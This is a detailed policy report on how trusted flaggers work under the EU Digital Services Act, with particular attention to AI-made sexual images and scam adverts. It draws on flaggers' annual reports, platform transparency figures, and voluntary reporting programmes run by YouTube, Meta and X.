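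Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, complains that consumer organisations are only marginally represented among trusted flaggers. It has an interest in saying so, but the register supports the claim, listing only a few among its 71 trusted flaggers. Consumer groups hear from people who have lost money, so they could tell a platform which celebrity's cloned face is currently being used to sell a fake investment. A bank knows about the payments but may never see the advert.

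### From notice to decision

Article 16 of the DSA requires every hosting service, whatever its size, to let people report illegal content electronically. A notice should contain:

- an explanation of why the item is illegal;
- its exact location, usually a web address;
- the sender's name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

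The explanation in a notice matters more for an AI-made image than for most content, because a moderator cannot tell from the image that the woman in it never posed. An organisation that has spoken to her can say that she did not.

A victim may also not want the person who posted the image to learn who reported it. An organisation that sends the notice gives its own name instead of hers. People who report for themselves also have some protection, since platforms need not identify them unless it is strictly necessary, according to guidelines that the EDPB (2026), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, put out for public consultation.

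The platform confirms that it has received the notice, decides what to do and tells the sender. If the sender is a trusted flagger, the platform must have technical and organisational measures that give the notice priority and ensure a decision "without undue delay". The DSA does not set a deadline in hours or days. A platform may also have to choose between trusted flaggers if, for example, one reports child abuse images and another reports counterfeit handbags. eco thinks severity and urgency should determine the order, which seems right, although a flagger concerned with less shocking harms could then wait a long time.

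Courts and some public authorities can issue orders to act against illegal content under Article 9, but a trusted flagger cannot. Trusted flagger status gets an organisation a quicker answer to its notices, but the platform can still reject them.

Under the DSA, a host is not liable for illegal content that its users store if it does not know about the content, or acts quickly once it does. A notice can provide that knowledge if it is precise enough for a diligent host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host that ignores a clear notice about a child abuse image therefore risks liability for the image itself. Anyone's notice can have this effect, but a trained analyst is more likely to write one that meets the standard.

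That pressure could also lead platforms to remove legal material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19, two groups that defend free expression, warn in a joint submission (2026) that platforms may check a trusted flagger's notice less thoroughly because they expect it to be right. They give no figures, but platforms have an incentive to do so, because checking takes time and a company that has removed an item need not worry about being liable for it.

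Differences between national laws make the decision harder. The EU has no uniform ban on AI-made abuse images, for example, so an analyst in one country may send an accurate notice about an image that is legal in another. The platform can then block the image only where it is illegal, or remove it everywhere under its own terms of service. EFF and ARTICLE 19 object to a passage in the Commission's draft guidelines suggesting that a careful assessment of a notice may allow a platform to identify illegality in other member states too. Their objection is stronger for speech than for material that almost every country bans.

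If the platform removes or restricts the item, it must send the person who posted it a statement of reasons and submit a copy to the public EU database. The statement gives the legal or contractual ground for the decision and explains how to challenge it. If the platform leaves the item up, it publishes no statement, so the database cannot show how often platforms reject notices. The trusted flagger receives the refusal and can use the platform's complaint procedure, go to an out-of-court dispute body or complain to a Digital Services Coordinator.

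The flaggers' annual reports are a better source. Article 22 requires each organisation to state how many notices it sent, broken down by platform, type of illegal content and action taken. The organisation must also explain how it protects its independence and send the report to its Coordinator. It need not state how the content was made, so a charity could send 500 notices about nudified photos, report them all as "cyber violence" and still comply with the law.

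### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission published draft guidelines on trusted flaggers on 29 May 2026. They will not be binding, but Coordinators and platforms are likely to follow much of them. The consultation responses show what the guidelines would change in practice.

The draft contains a common application form, which should reduce the differences between countries such as Ireland and Belgium. The Commission also wants Coordinators to request no more evidence than they need. Coordinators could take applications out of order to fill gaps in expertise, which could help an organisation that specialises in deepfakes if nobody else in its country does that work. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Private companies can become 'trusted flaggers,' EU digital law draft guidance says* that commercial applicants would face closer scrutiny. Euroconsumers welcomes the common form but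 wants the Commission to make clear that applicants need not supply every document on it.

The Commission recommends that platforms offer trusted flaggers a dedicated channel and an application programming interface (API), which would let a flagger's software send notices directly to the platform's. This would make a real difference to an analyst who has found the same image at 200 addresses. The Commission also recommends an additional verification step for these notices. eco objects that none of this is in the DSA, and that Article 22 lets platforms use the same reporting mechanism for trusted flaggers as for everyone else. eco is right about the mechanism, but Article 22 also requires platforms to take the measures needed to give trusted flaggers' notices priority, so it seems reasonable for the Commission to recommend some.

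The reporting changes could matter more for anyone trying to measure AI misuse. According to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers*, the draft template would have flaggers give details of individual notices, including the legal provision they relied on, whether the platform disputed the notice and what action it took, and the Commission recommends that platforms say in a statement of reasons when they acted on a trusted flagger's notice. The Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups, also wants platforms to publish the share of these notices they accept and reject, with separate figures for government flaggers.

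None of the fields the Initiative describes would record whether AI was involved. The legal provision could indicate this in a country with a separate offence for deepfakes, but if a country prosecutes them under general privacy or harassment rules, the reports would still mix them with other cases.

The Commission extended the deadline for comments on its draft trusted flagger guidelines from 26 June to 10 July and planned to adopt them in the second half of 2026 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines*, 2026). They were still a draft on 18 November, when Jahangir wrote about them. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), on which the national Coordinators sit, met the next day, and its summary of the meeting does not mention their adoption. Until a final text appears, applicants and platforms have to work from the DSA and whatever their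 national Coordinator has published.

### One image in four places

Suppose a man in Milan uses a stand-alone nudify app on a holiday photo of his former girlfriend. He posts the result on a large social network and sends it to her brother in a private message. A stranger copies the post to an image-sharing site with a dozen employees. The woman contacts Permesso Negato, a Milan non-profit whose areas as a trusted flagger include cyber violence against women. Since 2025, Italian law has made it an offence to pass on or publish a deceptive AI-made image of someone without their consent if it causes them harm. This offence covers the private message as well as the posts, but the duty to give trusted flaggers' notices priority applies only on the large social network.

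Article 22 does not apply to the app, because the article covers services that publish what users post, and this app shows the picture only to the man. That would change if the app had a public gallery and the picture appeared there. If he downloaded the app from an app store, Permesso Negato could send the store a notice about the app's listing, because the store is itself an online platform. But Permesso Negato would have to show that the app is illegal, and a law against spreading such images may not make the tool used to create them illegal.

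Permesso Negato sends the social network the address of the post and explains that the woman never posed for the picture and did not consent to it. The notice falls within Permesso Negato's area of expertise, so the network must give it priority. If the woman had reported the post herself, the network would still have had to decide in a timely and diligent way, but it could have left her notice in the ordinary queue.

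The small site shows the picture to the public, but only platforms that are at least medium-sized must give trusted flaggers' notices priority, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in its *Public consultation on draft guidelines on trusted whistleblowers*. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are generally exempt. The site must accept the notice and assess it properly, but it can deal with it after all the others. Permesso Negato can also write to the company that rents the site its servers. That company must accept notices too, but it does not publish the picture, so it has no duty to give a trusted flagger priority, however large it is.

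The exemption spares small firms a burden they might struggle with. It also means that a flagger's status has no legal effect at small sites, where a copied picture may stay up for years. These sites can still be harmful, since an image host needs very few employees to serve a very large number of pictures.

The priority duty does not apply to the private message, because the man chose who would receive it. An open channel that anyone can join may count as public, even on the same app. If the service is end-to-end encrypted, the company cannot see the picture unless a recipient sends the company a copy. The brother can keep the message as evidence and show it to the police, who may be able to do more than Permesso Negato can.

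### Chatbots and image generators

The result would be much the same if the man had made the picture with a general chatbot. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", the category for search services with at least 45 million monthly EU users. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The heavier duties that come with this designation apply from around the start of 2027.

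The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) includes removing illegal content among these duties. But the rules on notices in Article 16 apply to hosting services, the duty to prioritise trusted flaggers' notices in Article 22 applies to online platforms, and neither article mentions search engines. Designation therefore does not, by itself, require OpenAI to prioritise these notices. OpenAI must assess and reduce the serious risks that its service creates, including the spread of illegal content. The DSA lists cooperation with trusted flaggers as one possible way to do this, and the Commission could press OpenAI to adopt it.

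The Commission designated the forum Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms on the same day. Both already had to give priority to trusted flaggers' notices, because that duty applies to all platforms of medium size or larger, designated or not.

Notices also work poorly for chatbots in practice. A notice identifies one item at one address, which the platform can then remove. A picture that a chatbot has just made for one user has no public address, and deleting it does not stop the next user from requesting another. An organisation that wants the chatbot to refuse such requests has to persuade the company to change its safeguards, or persuade a regulator to require the change.

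Some features of a chatbot, such as a public page where users share what they have made, may still count as an online platform. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

None of the 28 services the Commission has designated as very large is a stand-alone image generator. Images from a generator built into a social network are easier to report, because users often publish them there. If someone makes a sexual image with Grok and posts it on X, a trusted flagger can notify X of the post and X must give the notice priority. If Grok gives the image only to the person who requested it, there is no public post to report.

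## What the records of notices show

Three sets of public records cover what happens after a trusted flagger sends a notice. Flaggers publish the yearly reports that Article 22 requires, platforms publish transparency reports on their moderation, and the European Commission runs a database of the statements of reasons that platforms issue when they restrict content.

### A year at Point de Contact

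Point de Contact is a French association that takes reports of online abuse from the public and has been a trusted flagger since March 2025. According to its *Rapport de Transparence 2025* (2026), it received 122,317 reports that year, nearly three times as many as in 2024. About 49,000 came through INHOPE, the hotline network. Four lawyers processed only 79,691 of the year's reports, roughly 90 each per working day, with the help of software that identified already known images.

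The lawyers judged 45,086 items illegal, which is 37% of the reports received and 57% of those they processed. Nobody had time to process about a third of the reports. The annual report also gives the figure 45,825, but its percentage matches the lower number, which Point de Contact (2026) gave to the press.

Point de Contact then sent 29,640 notices. It sent none for the remaining illegal items, either because they were child abuse imagery hosted abroad, which it passed to the hotline in the host country, or because they disappeared before the lawyers could write to the company. Of the items it sent notices for, 28,800 (97%) are now offline.

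That figure depends heavily on one company. OVHcloud, a French hosting firm, received 26,543 of the notices because offenders were using an image site on its servers to exchange child abuse material. Point de Contact sent 3,097 notices to all other recipients, and 73% of those led to removal.

Point de Contact counts an item as removed once people in France can no longer reach it, whether or not the company has replied. OVHcloud formally confirmed 16 removals, and another 26,523 items became unavailable without formal confirmation. The notices probably caused most of these disappearances, but the image site may have deleted some files for its own reasons, and uploaders sometimes take illegal pictures down themselves.

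Results also vary by type of material. All but 34 of the 27,491 items concerning child protection are offline, compared with 64% of the 1,532 items concerning other sexual abuse. INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) gives 64% as the rate for non-consensual intimate images, which make up most of this second category, but the category also includes sextortion, sexual harassment and depictions of rape published without a warning. Very large platforms removed 86% of the material in this category, and hosting companies removed about 60%. Point de Contact says that companies often do not regard an intimate image of an adult as "manifestly" illegal, so they take longer to deal with it. Companies would usually have the same doubt about a nudified photo.

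Only 715 of the 29,640 notices, or 2.4%, went to online platforms, the only services that must give trusted flaggers priority. Point de Contact's new status therefore had no legal effect on the rest, which went to hosting companies and internet access providers. The organisation wants the EU to extend the priority duty to those companies and to search engines.

### The same platforms, different flaggers

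e-Enfance, a second French organisation, is a useful comparison because it worked in the same year and under the same national law. It runs 3018, a helpline for young people who face harassment or abuse online. Its *Transparency Report 2025* lists 4,150 requests to remove content or accounts. e-Enfance made 1,946 of these as a trusted flagger. Another 2,199, more than half of the total, were about private messaging services, where trusted flagger status does not apply.

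| Platform | Point de Contact: removed / notified | e-Enfance: removed / notified |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 48 / 58 (83%) | 845 / 1,021 (83%) |
| Telegram | 124 / 132 (94%) | 29 / 36 (81%) |
| Instagram | 45 / 54 (83%) | 181 / 326 (56%) |
| Snapchat | 2 / 7 (29%) | 97 / 227 (43%) |
| YouTube | 2 / 10 (20%) | 18 / 52 (35%) |
| X | 197 / 388 (51%) | 15 / 65 (23%) |

TikTok treated Point de Contact and e-Enfance alike, but Instagram and X did not, partly because the two organisations reported different kinds of content. Point de Contact's notices to X were mostly about hate speech, and X removed 60% of the hate speech reported. X refused all 57 notices about false information and took down all ten intimate images. e-Enfance deals largely with the harassment of minors, where a moderator may need to know the history between two pupils to see why a post is cruel. A platform's removal rate therefore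 depends on who is reporting and about what, and some of these numbers are too small to support any conclusion.

The Austrian institute ÖIAT, which runs an internet ombudsman service and a site that warns about scams, had less success. ÖIAT's *Trusted Flagger Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) covers 164 notices about 456 items. Platforms deleted 45% of the items and left 47% up. The rest were already gone or drew no reply. ÖIAT found that platforms remove links to phishing pages fairly quickly and reliably, but often leave up pictures that violate a person's right to their own image, because judging whether such a picture is illegal requires weighing competing interests.

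Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation that looks for networks of fraudulent adverts, is at the other extreme. Its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* records 1,468 reports to Meta between April and December 2025, of which 1,465 led to action. Each report covered many pages, and in total Meta removed 26,255 pages and about 5.9 million adverts. Running the same advert from thousands of pages is hard to explain innocently, which probably helps to account for the 99.8% rate.

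The German federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, sent three reports to the marketplace AliExpress in 2025, and none led to a deletion, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*. One report concerned a children's toy banned from sale in the EU. Facebook took seven days to act on a seller who posed as a bankrupt animal sanctuary and charged €25 for shoes that cost €3 on Temu. The federation has complained to the German Digital Services Coordinator about Google.

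The Hungarian hotline is a trusted flagger but not a civil society organisation, because it belongs to the state media authority, NMHH. NMHH's *Internet Hotline Annual Report 2025* records 2,575 reports, over 50% more than the year before. The authority's summary of it gives no removal figures.

### How small the flaggers' share is, and of what

Platforms count the same process from the other end. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025. In those six months trusted flaggers sent 401 notices about content on Facebook, and Meta removed content in response to 317 of them. Users sent 653,888. The flaggers' share can look modest or vanishingly small, depending on the total one sets it against:

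| Facebook, January to June 2025 | Flaggers | Total | One flagger item for every |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notices of illegal content | 401 | 654,289 | 1,600 |
| Notices that led Meta to act | 317 | 126,878 | 400 |
| Posts removed on Meta's own initiative, without spam | 317 | 12.9 million | 41,000 |
| Posts removed on Meta's own initiative | 317 | 23.8 million | 75,000 |

Each of these denominators suits a different question. The notices that led Meta to act are the best basis for measuring trusted flaggers' share of useful outside reporting. The 23.8 million removals cover Facebook's whole clean-up operation, in which 10.9 million items were spam and software made most of the decisions. In that total, a fake nude of a schoolgirl counts the same as an advert for pills. The choice of denominator can also reflect interests, since the bottom row makes civil society's role look smallest and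 a funder defending that role has reason to look for a denominator more favourable than the top row.

Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) shows a similar pattern for the same months, with 211 notices from trusted flaggers, 414,999 notices in total and 14.3 million posts that Meta removed on its own initiative. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 82 notices from trusted flaggers and about 27.8 million removals, or one such notice for every 339,000 removals. National authorities also sent Meta more orders than trusted flaggers sent notices, with 2,645 orders to act against content on its two services.

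These proportions can reverse when adverts are counted instead of notices. Debunk.org's 1,468 reports are negligible beside the million notices that Meta received in half a year, but the 5.9 million adverts that disappeared after those reports are equivalent to more than half of the 10.7 million adverts and other commercial items that Meta removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. This comparison is rough, because the periods overlap only partly and Meta may not count every advert that vanishes with a deleted page, but it shows that a single notice can cover many adverts.

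The number of user notices also depends on how easy it is to send one. In October 2025 the Commission accused Meta of not giving users an easy and accessible way to flag illegal content on either service (The Irish Times, *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online*, 2025). If the Commission is right, a better form would bring in more user notices and shrink the flaggers' share, even if flaggers did nothing differently.

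Meta acted on 79% of trusted flaggers' notices about Facebook, against 19% of users' notices. On Instagram the figures were 59% and 21%. This is reasonable evidence that flaggers write better notices or choose clearer cases, although moderators may also check their notices less sceptically. According to a note under both tables, a technical fault prevented Meta from assigning another 339 flagger reports to either service, and none of them led to removal or restriction. Including these reports weakens the evidence somewhat, because it lowers flaggers' success rate for the two services together from 72% to 46%, but that is still about twice the users' rate.

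Priority made little difference to speed on Facebook, where the median time to act was 8.4 hours for trusted flaggers and 9.2 hours for notices in general. On Instagram, the medians were 10.3 hours for trusted flaggers and 29.0 hours for notices in general. Meta measures the time to its first action, even if a notice lists several items and the others take a week. Debunk.org measured the time until a formal decision, which averaged 75.4 hours, with weekly averages ranging from 7.4 to 332.8 hours. Both sets of figures may be correct, because a few very slow cases raise an average but barely change a median.

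Even a decision within a few hours may come too late to stop fraud. Debunk.org describes a network that offered fake refunds to people who had already lost money to scammers. Its adverts often ran for only six to 15 hours, so many must have finished before Meta decided on a notice. In such cases, a notice is useful mostly for getting the page closed before it runs another advert.

These platform figures all date from early 2025, when fewer than today's 90 organisations had trusted flagger status. Platforms first used a common reporting format in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

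### Why the counts do not match

e-Enfance says that it sent TikTok 1,021 notices in 2025. TikTok counted 82 from all trusted flaggers in the first half of the year. Both can be right only if e-Enfance sent more than nine tenths of its notices after June, or if TikTok counted many of them as something else.

The second explanation is plausible, because several platforms make it hard to tell who sent a notice. ÖIAT reports that a trusted flagger notifies TikTok from an ordinary TikTok account registered to the flagger's email address, using much the same form as any user. e-Enfance lists services, including Twitch and Temu, whose general forms do not mention trusted flaggers. Overcounting is also possible, since ÖIAT found that anyone could pass as a trusted flagger on Roblox by typing in an email address from the Commission's public list. Some organisations also use channels that platforms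 run voluntarily, and a company may leave those reports out of its Article 16 figures.

The EU database is of limited help in settling such differences. It has collected statements of reasons since September 2023, and anyone can search and download them, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The DSA requires platforms to state, where relevant, whether they acted on a notice or on their own investigation, but not whether the notice came from a trusted flagger or whether the content was made with AI. The statements are also anonymised, so flaggers who open the database, as those interviewed for *There is literally zero funding* did, cannot normally trace their own notices.

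Most of Point de Contact's work could not appear in the database. Hosting companies must explain their decisions to the customer, but only online platforms must send the Commission a copy of the explanation. Platforms removed 459 of the 28,800 items that went offline after Point de Contact's notices, so at most 1.6% of its successes could appear there. The real share is probably lower, because small platforms are exempt and the others send nothing if an item has already gone.

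Even a removal that does reach the database may be recorded as a breach of the platform's rules rather than of the law, because platforms often check a notice against their own rules first and turn to national law only if the content complies with them. All 442 removals that Meta attributed to trusted flaggers on its two services were for breaches of its own policies, and none of the notices led it to restrict content as illegal. A researcher who counted only decisions based on illegality would miss them all. ÖIAT argues that this order of checking conflicts with the duty to decide on flaggers' notices without delay. The basis for the decision also matters to the victim, because content that breaks only national law usually stays visible abroad.

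Since the change of format, platforms' reports have used the same categories as the database, so people can check one against the other, as CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data* points out. This will help to catch a platform whose totals do not match, but it will not help a charity find out what happened to its 1,021 notices.

### Removal is not accuracy

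Debunk.org treats its 99.8% takedown rate as a sign of accuracy. The rate does show that Meta nearly always agreed with Debunk.org that the pages broke Meta's advertising and community rules, which was the standard Debunk.org had set out to apply. Some violations of those rules are also illegal, but not all are.

Platforms also make mistakes, so a removal does not prove that the content was illegal, or even that it broke the platform's rules. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that nearly 50 million moderation decisions have been overturned under the DSA. A refusal does not prove that a notice was mistaken either. AliExpress removed nothing in response to the consumer federation's three notices, although at least one was about a plainly banned product.

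Removal rates also create a poor incentive. An organisation that wants to look reliable can raise its rate by reporting only obvious cases, such as phishing pages, and leaving out fake nudes that a platform may refuse to remove. It would then be less useful to the people who most need an organisation to argue their case.

To measure accuracy directly, a lawyer with no stake in the result would have to recheck a random sample of notices without knowing what the platform had decided. Point de Contact, Debunk.org and ÖIAT report no such test. It would not be expensive, since a few hundred notices would be enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 20% one.

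### What platforms would have found anyway

The records cannot show what would have stayed online without the flaggers. Suppose a charity sends 100 notices and the platform removes 80 items. The charity made the difference in only 20 cases if the platform's own software would have found the other 60 by the next morning, and in all 80 if the software would have found none, but the annual report would be the same either way.

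The same gap affects platforms' claims about themselves. Meta removed over 344,000 adverts for nudify apps between November 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), but it does not say how many it found unaided and how many it found after journalists, researchers or users complained.

Platforms could narrow the gap at little cost by recording, when a flagger's notice arrives, whether their systems had already marked the item for review. They would need to update these figures regularly because their detection capacity changes. Social Media Today reported that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 during 2026, and the company plans to replace human moderators with AI systems. Those systems may find more than the staff did, or less of the material that needs a person to understand its context.

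Notice counts and removal figures also leave out some of what flaggers achieve. Point de Contact adds hashes of illegal images to a shared list called Disrupt, so one notice can lead other companies to block copies that nobody reports. Its lawyers also tell victims which law applies and where to go next.

The evidence that companies depend on notices from civil society organisations is strongest outside the large social networks. Facebook uses software to search its own service, and trusted flaggers account for a tiny part of what it removes. Hosting companies generally do not look through their customers' files, so they learn about illegal images mainly when somebody reports them. OVHcloud received 26,447 notices about child abuse material from Point de Contact alone in 2025. Nearly all of them may concern a single site, so they do not show that hosts in general depend on hotlines to the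 same degree. But they suggest that civil society organisations matter most on services where the law gives their notices no priority.

### The missing AI figures

None of these records gives a count of AI misuse. ÖIAT says that AI-generated videos about war formed part of a large group of its notices to TikTok, but files them under headings such as hate speech and violence. Debunk.org describes gambling adverts with deepfakes of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, but does not say how many of the 1.5 million adverts in that scheme used them. None of the 18 legal provisions that Point de Contact relied on in its notices deals specifically with AI-made content.

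Meta's tables come closest to a figure for sexual deepfakes. In the first half of 2025, trusted flaggers sent nine notices about intimate images of adults on Facebook and Instagram, and seven led to removal. At most nine notices in that category can therefore have concerned nudified photos, though there may be more among the 339 reports that Meta could not assign to a category. A single notice may also have listed several images. Flaggers may have reported other nudified photos as harassment, or as child exploitation if they showed children.

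A compulsory label for synthetic media in all three sets of records would help, but only when the person filling in the form can recognise such media. Companies that report to NCMEC already have a box for this, but they left it blank for most of the AI-made files that NCMEC staff later identified. Flaggers who have spoken to the victim are better placed to know whether the material is synthetic, so a box on their notices would probably produce more reliable figures than one for a platform's moderators.

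## Reporting channels that platforms and AI companies run by choice

Platforms gave selected organisations a faster way to report content long before the law required it. The DSA formally recognised this voluntary practice, as *Unresolved concerns regarding the regulations for trusted flaggers* notes. Many of the older channels still run alongside those under Article 22, and outside the EU they are often the only priority channels.

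In a voluntary flagger scheme, the company chooses the members, usually non-profits and public agencies with a track record in some field. Members get a special form, an email address or a contact person, and moderators review their reports before those of ordinary users. Members mostly report breaches of the company's own rules, which can prohibit more than the law does. The company tells them what it decided, often without giving reasons. It can drop a member or close the scheme, since no law gives members a right to a place.

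### Forty-seven schemes

The European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026) used interviews, desk research and available statistics to map these channels, and identified 47 schemes. Platforms run 31 of them, civil society organisations 12 and governmental bodies four, according to Radel-Cormann's *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (2026). The most common subjects are intellectual property, cyber violence and the protection of minors, and cyber violence against women. Nudified photos fit the last two categories, but scams are not among the most common subjects.

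The schemes often chose their members by reputation. This is quicker than requiring an application with audited accounts, and it probably brings in competent organisations, but it favours those that company staff already know. Two people who have become experts on nudify apps may be unable to join. Jahangir, Vialle and Moses (2024) reported in *More Questions Than Flags* that several organisations they spoke to had never heard of the channels. Platforms have little reason to advertise the channels, because they could not deal with all the reports they might receive.

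The number of schemes does not show how many reports they handle, since Meta and JeuxVideo.com, a French video game site, each count as one. Official trusted flaggers account for only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to a Commission figure cited by Euroconsumers. Judging by the figures Google and Meta publish, their voluntary channels seem much busier than the official one.

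### YouTube's Priority Flagger programme

YouTube accepts only non-governmental organisations and government agencies as Priority Flaggers. They apply through their local contact at YouTube or Google, so organisations that already have one are at an advantage. They must attend training on YouTube's rules, and YouTube looks for members that report often and are usually right. Members get a web form for reporting, priority review and occasional further training, and they can see the decisions on their reports. Moderators apply the same standards to these reports as to anyone else's.

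The channel is only for breaches of YouTube's rules. An organisation that thinks a video breaks national law must use a separate legal form, so a charity reporting a fake sexual video of a woman may have to decide whether a complaint under the rules or the law is more likely to succeed, or make both. Google's *View our partner programmes* also distinguishes the voluntary scheme from the route for trusted flaggers under the DSA.

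YouTube can remove a member that does not take part "significantly", so a small organisation that sees a serious deepfake only twice a year could lose its place. YouTube can also change or suspend the programme at its sole discretion. All members must accept a non-disclosure agreement. YouTube does not specify in its public rules what the agreement covers, but a charity bound by it will probably hesitate to publish complaints about slow replies. Trusted flaggers under the DSA, by contrast, must publish what platforms did with their notices.

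In one quarter's totals, which Google had online in March 2025, organisations were the first to detect 63,797 of the videos that YouTube removed, users 266,797, government agencies one, and software more than 9.1 million. Organisations were first to detect less than 1% of the removed videos, but about a fifth of those that a person noticed first. Both shares are much larger than those of trusted flaggers on Facebook. The figures do not show how many of the videos involved AI, or how many of those that organisations detected would soon have been found by software.

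YouTube's fast-track flagging programme used to accept individuals as well as organisations. Tubefilter (2021) reported that some of these individuals were unhappy because YouTube had withdrawn tools and communicated badly. One left after six years and tens of thousands of reports. In April 2022 YouTube changed the terms to admit only organisations and public authorities (Saliou 2022, *YouTube closes its fast-track content flagging program to individuals*).

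The flagger LightCode Gaming objected that 12 individuals had reported 9.5 million videos from 2018 to 2021, about 60 times as many as 200 non-governmental organisations. These are counts of reports, so they do not show how many of the videos broke the rules. A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter (2022) that automated systems could take over the individuals' work and had been first to detect 92% of the videos removed in the last quarter of 2021. Automated systems may well be able to replace individual flaggers in finding spam, but they are less likely to catch a video that looks harmless unless the viewer knows that the person in it never said those words.

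### Meta's Trusted Partner programme

Meta's programme is broader. Its partners can report posts, accounts, pages and groups on Facebook and Instagram, and can also ask Meta to restore a hacked account or shut down the account of someone the police have arrested. According to Meta's *Bringing local context to our global standards* (2023), the programme had over 400 partners in 113 countries, chosen for their experience of monitoring social media, their interest in Meta's policies and their commitment to safety.

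Partners also have a role in removal decisions that trusted flaggers lack. Under some of its policies, Meta removes a false claim only if expert partners judge that it is likely to contribute to imminent violence. If someone posts a recording in which a religious leader's cloned voice calls for an attack on a neighbouring village, a moderator abroad may not recognise the voice, the village or the danger. A local partner's judgement could then decide whether the recording stays up.

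Meta does not always accept its partners' judgement. One partner reported posts that falsely linked a man to the Islamic State group, including one with a doctored photo. Meta replied that the posts did not break its rules, and removed them only after the man was killed and the partner sent Meta a news report of his death.

This account comes from Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023), the most detailed outside review of the programme. Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, is a partner in the programme and receives other funding from Meta. The two agreed in 2021 to review the programme together, but Meta withdrew the following year. Internews went ahead with interviews, surveys and informal conversations with 24 partners, about 5% of the 465 in the programme by February 2023. It did not publish their names or most of their countries.

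Almost all the partners interviewed had waited more than a month for a reply at some point, and more than a third had waited several months. Internews waited 232 days for an answer about posts inciting violence against LGBT people, and Meta then left the posts up. Two partners had stopped reporting. After the Russian invasion of 2022, Ukrainian partners usually heard back within 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia waited weeks or months during the Tigray war.

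Many partners outside Ukraine who got good service did so by messaging someone they knew at Meta on WhatsApp or Signal, so that service depended on particular people staying in their jobs. One partner's results improved dramatically when a new employee took over its country. Another, on hearing about layoffs at Meta, worried that it would get no more replies if it lost one contact.

Meta objected that such a small sample did not give a full or accurate picture. The objection is reasonable because Internews could approach only partners it already knew, and those with grievances may have been more willing to talk. But Internews would have had a better sample if Meta had not refused to tell its other partners about the review. Meta also declined to provide average response times, although it said it generally expected to deal with reports in one to five days.

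Meta published such figures after a case from Haiti. In May 2023 a user posted a video of a crowd trying to reach a suspected gang member in a police cell, with someone calling for a lynching. A partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, concluded that after such a delay the video should have stayed up as newsworthy. It recommended that Meta assess how well it responded to partners. The results are in Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025):

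| Worldwide | April to June 2022 | April to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Items sent on for policy review | over 40 | over 600 |

The programme got busier and somewhat faster. Its volume far exceeds the 951 notices that trusted flaggers sent about Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025, including those that Meta could not assign to either service. The comparison is loose, because the 951 came only from the EU and one notice can list many items, but it suggests that most expert reporting to Meta still goes through the channel that Meta controls.

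Meta's figures are consistent with the complaints. On 21 June 2022, in a quarter when Meta's median response time was about one day, Internews sent the report that took 232 days. A median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and a report that never gets an answer has no response time to count. One of the partners in the review estimated that about 20% of its reports still took weeks or got no answer, which is close to the 19% of cases that Meta did not resolve within five days in 2024. Meta does not say how long those cases took or how often it acted on partners' reports, and it does not separate AI-made content from the rest.

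The figures also stop in mid-2024, before Meta loosened its moderation rules in January 2025. DRF (2026), a digital rights group, told the Oversight Board that abuse that resurfaces months or years later often gets low priority or falls outside the scope of escalation, even when a trusted partner handles it. This is a particular problem for fake nudes, because anyone who saved a copy can post it again.

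### When the company changes its mind

Twitter, now X, set up a Trust and Safety Council in 2016. About 100 outside organisations, including child protection and civil rights groups, advised it on harassment, abuse and self-harm. In December 2022, weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dissolved the council by email, shortly before a planned meeting. The council did not review posts, so dissolving it did not close a reporting channel, but its members lost regular access to company staff. The experience of Meta's partners suggests that such contacts can matter more than the official reporting form.

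Organisations with trusted flagger status can still report to X, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires X to prioritise their notices. X left up about half of the content that Point de Contact reported in 2025, but it could not remove Point de Contact from the list of trusted flaggers.

Meta's fact-checking partners in the United States had no such protection. The programme began in December 2016, with PolitiFact among the first organisations to join. Fact-checkers assessed suspicious posts, but Meta set the rules, exempted politicians' speech and rarely removed anything as a result. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States, and the last American fact-checkers left that April, as Silberling (2025) reported in *Meta officially ends its US fact-checking program*.

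A false election video on Facebook may therefore reach American voters without a professional fact-checker's label. The effect on removals is probably small, since fact-checking seldom led to them. The fact-checkers had no say in Meta's decision. Trump, who had threatened to imprison Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was asked whether it was a response to his threats and answered "Probably, yeah". Zuckerberg gave censorship as the reason.

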